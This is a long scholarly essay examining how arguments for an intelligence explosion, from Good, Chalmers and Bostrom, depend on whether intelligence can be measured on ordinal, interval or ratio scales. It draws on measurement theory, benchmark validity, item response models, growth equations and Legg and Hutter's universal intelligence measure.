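# Measuring intelligence across humans and machines, and what singularity arguments assume about it

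## The intelligence explosion argument and the basics of measurement

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines more intelligent than people design still more intelligent machines, which do the same in turn, soon producing intelligence far above the human level. Many writers call this the singularity, though that word also has looser uses. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a process could happen, how fast it would run and what might stop it. Underlying their disagreement is an older dispute in psychology about what intelligence is and whether anyone can measure it. Calling a machine "far more intelligent" than a person assumes that intelligence comes in amounts that can be compared, and it is not obvious that it does.

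### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the intelligence explosion argument its classic form in the 1960s. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that anyone who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense. A small percentage increase in expense would then be enough for a baby Newton or better. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected science to then develop "explosively", by which he meant far faster than any science had before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely. His argument assumes, without defending the assumption, that a lizard,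 a baby and Newton can be placed on a single scale of intelligence.

Three years later, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, stated the argument that later writers quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that quotations of the passage often omit.

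The philosopher David Chalmers turned this paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first defined three levels. AI, in his usage, is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

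1. There will be AI, before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

Chalmers concludes from his premises that there will be AI++ before too long. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and he qualifies every premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest.

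Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. The extension premise depends on how the first AI is made, because some ways of making intelligence are hard to improve on. Ordinary reproduction is one, and brain simulation may be another, since beyond some point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Chalmers thinks machine learning and artificial evolution are different, because a better learning algorithm or a longer run should give a better system. The amplification premise draws on Good's reasoning and rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality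 thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Chalmers stipulates that intelligence depends only on behaviour and dispositions to behave, which sets aside the dispute over whether a machine could be conscious or really understand anything. He also separates intelligence from speed, so a system that does the same thinking twice as fast has not become more intelligent. He explicitly assumes, without yet defending it, that there is an intelligence measure, a rule that assigns any system a number for its intelligence. Without some comparison of this sort, he writes, the notions of AI+ and AI++ do not make sense.

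### What the numbers on a scale can mean

Psychologists were arguing about measurement long before the debate over superintelligent machines. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensation could be measured at all, and its members came little closer to agreement. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens thought they were really arguing about the meaning of the word "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed that measurement is any assignment of numerals to things by a rule, and classified the resulting scales by how much the numbers can be changed without losing information about the things. Three of these types of scale matter here.

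| Scale | What the numbers carry | Changes that do no harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals by scratching |
| Interval | Order and the relative size of differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius; calendar dates |
| Ratio | All of this, and multiples counted from a true zero | Multiplying by a positive constant | Temperature in kelvin; length; duration |

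Temperature is the standard example because it appears twice in the table. Ratios between Celsius temperatures depend on where the scale puts its zero, which is the freezing point of water and not an absence of heat. A day at 20°C has twice the Celsius reading of a day at 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68° and 50°. Equal differences stay equal on both scales. The step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so 200 kelvin is twice as hot as 100 kelvin, and the ratio is the same in any other unit that starts from that zero. The two days are at about 283 and 293 kelvin, so the warmer one is about 3.5% hotter.

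In general, a statement is about the world, and not just about the numbers chosen, if it stays true under every harmless change of scale. According to the encyclopedia entry *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, science has little use for statements that fail this test. On an ordinal scale, few statements pass. "A is harder than B" and "C is the middle one of the five" pass, but statements about averages, "A is much harder than B" and "the gap is closing" do not.

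If an intelligence test only ranks machines, its scores cannot show whether progress is accelerating. Suppose five generations of machines score 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, which looks like steady progress. Replacing those scores with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 preserves the ranking but makes progress look explosive. Replacing them with 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and 193.75 also preserves the ranking, but makes progress appear to slow towards a ceiling of 200. Chalmers concedes that for any intelligence measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithm of the first, on which it fails. He therefore admits only measures that agree well enough with intuitive judgements of intelligence. Intuition may be of limited help, however, because people have little practice in judging intelligences far above their own.

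Even for temperature, it was hard to establish a scale with equal steps. Mercury, alcohol and air all expand when heated, but not in proportion to one another, so equal divisions on one thermometer correspond to unequal divisions on another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly until someone picks a standard. Realists about measurement reply that thermometers have improved over time, which is hard to explain unless there was a true value to get closer to.

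Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he thought the better tests were attempts to approximate interval scales and that the approximation was useful. He saw no need to define zero intelligence, because human attributes of this kind usually exist in an amount that is large compared with the variation between people. Similarly, people can discuss daily temperatures without referring to absolute zero. This reasoning works well for comparing schoolchildren, but it is much weaker when an argument depends on measuring the distance from a mouse to the cleverest human and then marking off the same distance again above the human.

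### Inferring a quantity that nobody can see

Intelligence tests record answers to questions, and researchers infer intelligence from those answers. Statisticians call this kind of quantity a latent variable, meaning that it is unobserved, inferred from test scores, and supposed to explain those scores. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) illustrates the idea with the remark that Einstein could not have come up with his famous equation without extraordinary intelligence. The remark treats Einstein's unobserved intelligence as the cause of an equation that anyone can see.

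Across a school, pupils with large vocabularies tend to be good at arithmetic as well. If a single ability produces that link, then among pupils with exactly the same amount of that ability, vocabulary scores should not help predict arithmetic scores. The statistical model fits if analysts find a variable that, when held constant, removes the correlations among all the tests.

A good fit is evidence for the variable but not proof, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of scores. Borsboom and colleagues argue that the procedure is hard to justify unless the latent variable is taken to be real, but that the models alone cannot show that it is. They also warn that the probabilities in these models can describe either one person or a group, which people who talk about "a system's intelligence" tend to overlook. If John's intelligence gives him a 70 per cent chance of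 correctly answering "2 + 2", that may mean that he would get it right seven times in ten, or that seven in ten people at his level always get it right and the other three never do. The usual data come from testing many people once, and they cannot distinguish between these two readings. A variable that describes differences across a population may therefore correspond to nothing at work inside any one member of it, whereas the explosion argument is about what an individual machine can do because of its intelligence.

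Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the property it is meant to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) did most to explain the term. The question of construct validity arises when there is no agreed standard to check a test against. The paper's imaginary example is a test proposed as a measure of proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They hardly correlate at all with social class or career plans, which counts against the rival idea that the test measures academic ambition. No single correlation is decisive, but confidence in the test grows as the results, including the near-zero correlations, match what a theory of anxiety would predict.

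Cronbach and Meehl also describe how people can come to trust a measure more than the judgments they first used to check it. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. It then proved more regular than touch, the kinetic theory of heat explained why, and today nobody would use touch to correct a thermometer. Similarly, Alfred Binet's intelligence test survived at first because its scores matched teachers' opinions of their pupils. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained of his stupidity, psychologists would believe the test and look for what was wrong in the classroom. But Cronbach and Meehl report no such theory to explain the Binet scale. In a later article, *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and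 differences in it cause differences in the scores, so correlations alone are not enough to make a test valid.

AI systems are mostly tested on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and checks on the validity of these benchmarks are patchy. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found that about half of the articles introducing them discussed validity and that nearly all had at least one weakness. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of check that Cronbach and Meehl had in mind. They gave 56 benchmarks to 53 models, grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, and compared how they ranked the models. Benchmarks meant to measure the same thing should agree more closely in their rankings than benchmarks meant to measure different things.

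They often did not behave that way. The accuracy score of BBQ, a popular benchmark for social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks, so a developer who reports it as evidence of low bias may be reporting good reasoning. Among capability tests, rankings frequently agreed as well between "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks as within each group. This could mean that a single ability underlies performance on all of them, or that the labels are loose. Desai and colleagues also found cases in which benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a subject, which is a reason not to conclude too quickly that there is a single ability.

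### The item response curve

Benchmarks have a practical defect besides. Each covers a narrow band of difficulty, so that weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100 per cent, and two models that took different benchmarks have no score in common. Schools met the same problem with pupils who sat different exams, and educational testers answered it with item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. The research group Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index, a single score for AI models, on this method. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the underlying formula:

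expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the capability of the system and D the difficulty of the test, both on the same scale. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. If the slope, α, is 1, a system whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. A system 2 units above the difficulty scores 88 per cent, and one 1 unit below scores 27 per cent. The first unit of capability above the midpoint adds 23 percentage points to the score, the second 15 and the third 7. Because the curve flattens in this way, scores on a nearly solved benchmark give little information about its best performers.

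The slope describes how sharply a test separates systems whose capability is near its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, about 145 on the index. To raise its score from 20 to 80 per cent, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

A computer estimates C, D and α by searching for the values that best reproduce a table of actual results, which in the 2025 study held 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does stretching the whole scale while shrinking the slopes to match, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of a benchmark called WinoGrande, which gave GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5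 one of 2.65. Epoch AI's index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, the first pair of numbers does not mean that GPT-5 is 66 per cent more capable than GPT-4, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

The zero and unit of C can be chosen freely, as on any interval scale, but differences in C are meaningful only as long as one keeps the formula. If we write c for e^C and d for e^D, the same curve becomes c^α / (c^α + d^α). Every predicted score stays the same. A system 2 units above a test on the old scale has about 7.4 times the test's value on the new one, and still scores 88 per cent. But equal differences in C become equal ratios in c, so a steady rise in C becomes exponential growth in c. Benchmark results cannot be used to choose between the two scales, because both predict the same scores.

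The formula also assumes that one number can represent everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues grant that this is false, but adopt it to see how far the simplest approach will go. José Hernández-Orallo, who has worked on tests for machines since the 1990s, points out that this method derives difficulty from who passes and who fails, so it cannot measure the difficulty of a problem that nobody has yet solved. In *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), he proposes calculating difficulty from the problem itself, as the amount of search needed to find its solution, and expressing it in bits on a ratio scale with a real zero.

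### Three questions to keep apart

People who ask whether machines can be "more intelligent" than humans, in the sense the argument requires, tend to combine three questions: whether there is one property we should call intelligence, whether one scale fits both people and machines, and whether differences on that scale have a meaningful size. A person can consistently answer yes to one of these and no to the next.

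Even if intelligence is one property and tests measure it well in people, the same tests may not measure it in a machine. Judging temperature by touch has a similar problem, although nobody disputes that temperature is a real property. When a steel spoon and a wooden spoon are both at room temperature, the steel one feels colder because it draws heat from the hand faster. Someone judging by touch could rank steel spoons correctly, and wooden spoons too, but would go wrong when comparing steel with wood. Likewise, an exam might rank people correctly and rank AI systems correctly, but a person and a system might get equal marks by such different means that we could learn nothing by comparing their marks. Chalmers himself raises a version of this doubt. He suggests that a notion of intelligence that works for humans may not extend to artificial systems, and that the correlations among human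 abilities may not hold among the abilities of those systems.

A shared scale also does not guarantee that its steps have a size. Geologists rank minerals from 1 to 10 by observing which ones scratch which. This ranking puts talc and diamond on one scale but does not show how much harder diamond is. More scratch tests could not have measured that difference, so engineers had to devise other procedures, including the Brinell and Vickers tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention that these tests yield ratio scales.

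The inference also fails in the other direction. The time taken to do a long division is measured on a ratio scale, with a true zero, and the same stopwatch can time a schoolchild and a computer. Yet hardly anyone would call that time a measure of intelligence, and Chalmers excludes speed from intelligence by definition.

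## The steps of the argument that need a measure

Chalmers admits that AI+ and AI++ make no sense unless people can compare intelligence between systems. Such a comparison only has to show which system is more intelligent, but he assumes a measure that gives each system a number. He calls this a simplification, and he later offers a version of the argument that doesn't use intelligence at all. In the main version, some steps use only the order of the numbers. Others use the distances between them or their ratios, and those steps fail if intelligence can only be ranked.

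### From "more intelligent" to "a hundred times as intelligent"

The early steps of the argument only require ranking intelligence, which does not need units. Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human. If the average human is the person in the middle of the ranking, this comparison holds on any scale that keeps the same order. AI+ only has to rank above every human. There may be other obstacles to ranking people and machines together.

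AI++ needs an interval scale, which is more than a ranking, because its definition compares two gaps. The machine must be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If some measure gives a mouse 1, the most intelligent human 10 and a certain machine 19, both gaps are 9 and the machine just qualifies. Taking the logarithm of each score keeps the order but puts the mouse at 0, the human at 1 and the machine at about 1.28. The upper gap is then little more than a quarter of the lower one, so the machine no longer qualifies. To qualify on the logarithmic scale, a machine would need a score of 100 on the original one.

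Chalmers also relies on differences when he argues for the amplification premise, which takes us from AI+ to AI++. He calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, human or artificial, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ (delta), and one system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃ and so on, and each system is significantly more intelligent than its creator. The argument has three steps:

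1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁. This is true by definition.
2. Each system in the series will create the next, absent defeaters.
3. If the series never ends, it reaches AI++.

Chalmers sees a possible gap at step 3, since someone could deny that any number of increases of δ adds up to the distance between AI+ and AI++. On an interval scale this denial would be a mistake, because enough equal steps will cover any finite distance. It is reasonable only if δ might represent less and less real improvement as the numbers rise. Chalmers responds by treating δ as a ratio and requiring a fixed multiple of human intelligence for AI++, such as 100 times. Enough increases would then reach AI++, but this requires a ratio scale. "Ten per cent more intelligent" has no meaning without a true zero, and Chalmers does not say what zero intelligence would be.

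### The proportionality thesis

Step 2 is the most contentious. A system can create a successor that is ahead by δ only if the ability to design intelligent systems keeps up with intelligence itself. The proportionality thesis is the claim that it does. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers restated the thesis as the claim that, for systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. It is enough for the argument if some class of systems can keep producing members of the same class, and if the thesis holds among them for one value of δ and for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

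If δ is a ratio, multiplying intelligence by δ each generation produces a hundredfold increase after log_δ 100 generations, rounded up to a whole number. This takes 7 generations if intelligence doubles each time, 49 if it grows by 10 per cent, and 463 if it grows by 1 per cent.

Chalmers's 2012 wording also fits a reading of δ as a fixed difference, which gives a very different result. Suppose the first gain is again 10 per cent, from 1 to 1.1, but every later generation also adds 0.1. Reaching 100 then takes 990 generations. If each generation took a year, the ratio version would reach superintelligence in about half a century, which fits the "decades" that Chalmers allows, while the difference version would take nearly a thousand years.

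Gains may also shrink. In Chalmers's example, a 10 per cent increase leads to only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation and 2.5 per cent in the one after. These gains compound to 1.155 times the starting value after two generations and 1.184 after three, and the total never exceeds about 1.21. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already rule this out, because every step must be at least δ. He is right about the definitions, but they cannot guarantee that real systems will keep improving by that much.

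A slower decline can also prevent an explosion. Suppose the gain at each generation is 10 per cent divided by the number of the generation, giving gains of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 per cent and so on. Growth then has no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase takes about 60 billion billion generations.

Chalmers thinks that gains are more likely to grow than to shrink, and supports this with a historical example. He suggests that Alan Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average human's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average human designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that a single case from the early years of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less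 able to design such a machine, so the example concerns design ability, not intelligence. He also doubts that the difference was small, since the computer itself could be evidence that Turing's design ability was far above average. This last dispute seems hard to settle without a measure of design ability.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is a teacher whom we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is one of the things teachers do, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubts that proportionality holds here, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better than another does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. He thinks a defender of the original argument could say that AI design is different, since the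 limits of the brain may hold pupils back. He was disappointed that none of the 26 responses to his article focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought his argument's success might largely depend on it.

### Whether intuition can fix the scale

Chalmers's concession about rescaling applies to the proportionality thesis as well as to the conclusion. If the most intelligent human scores 100 on some measure and each generation of machines gains 10 per cent, the 49th generation passes 10,000, a hundred times the human level. On a scale of base-10 logarithms, the human scores 2 and each generation adds about 0.041, so the percentage gain falls steadily from 2.1 per cent in the first generation to about 1 per cent by the 49th. A hundredfold increase on this scale means reaching 200, which takes 4,784 generations. For the same machines, then, the thesis that percentage gains keep up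 is true on the first scale and false on the second.

Changing the scale changes which machine the phrase "a hundred times as intelligent" refers to, but not the 49th machine's abilities. If someone could show directly that the 49th machine qualified as superintelligent, its score of only twice the human one on the logarithmic scale would not matter.

Critics who predict diminishing returns also depend on a scale. In the series that levels off at 1.21 times its starting value, each machine can be rescored as 1 divided by its remaining distance from that ceiling. The machines stay in the same order, but their scores are now 4.7, 8.8, 17, 34 and so on, nearly doubling each time and growing without limit.

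Chalmers requires a measure to agree with intuition, which rules out scales made up to give a particular result, such as the one just described. But a measure and its logarithm rank a mouse, an ape, an ordinary person and Einstein in the same order. To choose between them, we need intuitions about how large the gaps are, including for machines that nobody has encountered.

Chalmers's own judgements of this kind are not very reassuring. In his reply, he imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved over five years in the Manhattan Project. He judges that it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, if not a mouse. Yet the being's advantage could lie entirely in speed and numbers, and his definition of intelligence excludes speed. Responding to another commentator, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, he agrees that the boundary between speed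 and intelligence is not easy to draw and says that people could stipulate which improvements count as increases in intelligence, in which case the measure would rest partly on a decision.

Chalmers also measures distances in IQ points. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that an explosion would be nothing special, because average IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture develops too. Chalmers replies that 300 years at this rate would add 90 points, which would be AI+ at best and well short of AI++. That may be right, but no IQ test gives a score to a mouse, so we can't compare the 90 points with the distance between a mouse and a human.

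The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a different worry, that any measure humans devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answers that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an intelligence explosion on that measure would still matter enormously. This defends the conclusion's importance well, but it gives no reason to think that the proportionality thesis is true on that measure. The argument needs a single scale that matches what people mean by "far more intelligent" and on which each gain in intelligence produces a proportionate gain in design ability. A scale chosen because it matches what people mean may not have that proportionality.

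### Relative and absolute growth

An explosion must also be fast, and how fast intelligence grows again depends on the scale used to measure it. Thorstad distinguishes relative growth, which is the percentage change, from absolute growth, which is the difference. Going from 1 to 2 units of intelligence is the same relative growth as going from 2 to 4, and the same absolute growth as going from 2 to 3. Measuring relative growth therefore requires a ratio scale, while measuring absolute growth requires only an interval scale. A quantity that grows exponentially increases by the same percentage each year but by a larger amount, so its growth accelerates in absolute terms but not in relative terms.

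Exponential growth can be slow. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest, which grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even doubling every two years, it would take 20 years. For this reason, he says, most authors have faster growth in mind. The usual model is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate keeps rising and the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date.

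His example of what can go wrong is world population, which grew exponentially or even hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century. A famous 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations instead projects that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. It is easy to tell that the 1960 forecast failed, because everyone agrees how to count people. A forecast about machine intelligence would be harder to check.

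### Bostrom's growth model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, proposed a simple equation for the growth of machine intelligence:

dI/dt = O / R

The left-hand side is the rate at which intelligence, I, changes with time. O is optimization power, the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that lets anyone quantify it, and gives no units for any of the three quantities.

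As a system becomes more intelligent, it can put more effort into improving itself. If this effort rises in proportion to its intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall shows that if recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence, growth settles to a constant absolute rate and there is no explosion. This could happen if the easiest improvements come first. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth can be hyperbolic. In Bostrom's hyperbolic case, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at month 18.

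A simpler version with the same end date sets effort equal to I and recalcitrance equal to 18/I, with time t in months. The equation becomes dI/dt = I²/18, and if I starts at 1, the solution is I = 18/(18 − t). The table gives values for this solution and two rescaled versions.

| Month | I | Base-10 logarithm of I | I/(1 + I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
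| 16.2 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 17.98 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.999 |
| Approaching 18 | Infinity | Infinity | 1 |

All three columns describe the same machines in the same order. The logarithm grows much more slowly than I for most of the period, but it still goes to infinity at month 18. The last column rises from 0.5 to 1 without diverging, and month 18 looks much like the months before it.

Recalcitrance also changes with the scale. Suppose we measure effort separately, in hours of research for example, so that it is the same in all three columns. On the scale I, each extra unit takes less effort than the last. On the logarithmic scale, each takes the same effort, and on I/(1 + I), each takes more than the last. So whether machines become easier or harder to improve as they get better depends on the choice of scale, unless there is a reason to prefer one of the three.

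Each of these scales has a natural meaning in chess. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic quantity, player strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Suppose a chess program has strength I and its opponent's strength stays at 1. Then, leaving draws aside, I is the program's odds of winning, the logarithm of I is its Elo rating apart from some constants, and I/(1 + I) is its chance of winning. At month 16.2 the odds are ten to one and the chance is 91 per cent. At month 18 the odds are infinite, which just means that the program always beats this opponent.

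Ord compares such cases to a distinction in physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained a singularity at its edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact of the coordinates. No change of coordinates, however, would remove the singularity at the centre. Ord's example for AI is a system's average time between failures, which can go to infinity while the percentage of correct answers rises only to 100.

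Ord also shows that a vertical asymptote, the point at which a curve rises to infinity, survives every rescaling that turns unlimited growth into unlimited growth, such as taking a logarithm. The distinction between exponential and faster-than-exponential growth is less robust, since a quantity can grow faster than any exponential while its logarithm does not. A forecast of infinite intelligence at a given date therefore depends less on the choice of measure than the more modest claim that growth is faster than exponential. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. People who use these models usually think the models will fit for a while and then break down.

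### Time between generations

Time, unlike intelligence, has an undisputed ratio scale. In the simplified equation, going from I = 100 to I = 1,000 takes about five days, and the next tenfold increase takes about twelve hours. Rescaling I does not change these times. If designing and training a successor takes at least a week, the equation has stopped describing reality by then, whatever scale is used for intelligence. Ord proves more generally that when systems improve in separate steps, growth towards a vertical asymptote requires the time per step to fall towards zero fast enough that infinitely many steps fit into a finite period. If every step takes at least some fixed minimum time, there can be no asymptote, however large the improvements are.

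Chalmers gives an example in which the time per generation does fall fast enough. Each machine takes two years, by its own clock, to produce a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into four years if physics allowed it. It hardly matters here whether a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations or 990, because both fit into that time. But if the gains halved with each generation, to 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, even infinitely many generations would raise intelligence to only about 1.21 times its starting value.

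### A 33-million-fold increase

Thorstad thinks that doubts about the concept of general intelligence, and about applying it to machines, are "well taken". But these doubts are controversial, and many AI researchers are happy to speak of general intelligence. He believes that the singularity hypothesis fails even if one grants the concept, so he grants it and attacks the growth assumptions, including the assumption that good ideas will not become harder to find.

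He makes one exception. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad expects many readers to find this implausible. He says anyone who asserts it must explain what notion of intelligence makes it true, and why intelligence in that sense should bring proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

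Advocates of the hypothesis do not have to accept the figure. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom told an earlier critic that he uses processing power only to estimate the hardware needed to replicate human cognition, not to measure or define intelligence. But advocates who reject hardware as the measure need another one before they can say that intelligence has grown exponentially or will do so.

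Thorstad argues that the available measures support the opposite view. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance. However, the research measured performance in chess and Go by Elo rating, on which 400 points conventionally correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of winning. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow a thousandfold in twelve years. Ord concludes that it is unclear whether progress in computer chess is better described as linear or exponential.

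So the chess results are weaker evidence against exponential growth than Thorstad takes them to be. But he also asked for a reason to expect proportional gains in design ability, and growth in the odds of winning is not such a reason. A program whose odds of winning at chess have grown a thousandfold is not necessarily a thousand times better at designing chess programs, and may not be able to design them at all.

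## The view that intelligence is one quantity any agent can have

Few people would call a program intelligent if all it can do is play superb chess. One explanation is that intelligence is success at many different tasks. If that is right, a definition of intelligence does not need to mention humans. A fly, a person and a computer program all act on their surroundings with better or worse results, so each would have some amount of the same quantity. A precise definition of that quantity would give the explosion argument the measure that Chalmers assumed.

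### Success in every environment

The best-known definition of this kind comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) reviewed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the statement that intelligence is how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure because an IQ score only compares a person with other people. There is no stable population of machines to compare against, and some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Tests designed for people also rely on facts about people that may not hold for machines. A program made of separate routines for number series, shapes and analogies might get a respectable IQ score and be useless at everything else.

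In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent isn't told its goal and has to learn what brings reward, as an animal does in training. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. They think that almost any game, test or problem can take this form.

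They write the intelligence of an agent π as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. No environment pays out more than 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A trillion random digits have no such program.
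- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ adds up the weighted rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that prefers simple explanations will tend to do well if simple environments have the most weight.

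Legg and Hutter checked that the formula ranks some basic agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. A crude learner that records which actions have led to reward scores higher, and its score rises if it remembers more of the past or plans a step further ahead. These rankings are some evidence that Υ captures what people mean by intelligence, but the agents are so simple that few rival measures would rank them differently.

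### A change of reference machine

Suppose there are only two environments. The first has a complexity of 1 bit and a weight of 1/2, and the second has a complexity of 3 bits and a weight of 1/8. Agent A earns 0.4 in the first environment and 1.0 in the second, while agent B earns 0.8 and 0.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Complexities 1 and 3 | 0.4 × 1/2 + 1.0 × 1/8 = 0.325 | 0.8 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/8 = 0.40 |
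| Complexities 3 and 1 | 0.4 × 1/8 + 1.0 × 1/2 = 0.55 | 0.8 × 1/8 + 0 × 1/2 = 0.10 |

B is more intelligent than A in the first row. Swapping the complexities in the second row makes A five and a half times as intelligent as B, although neither agent has changed.

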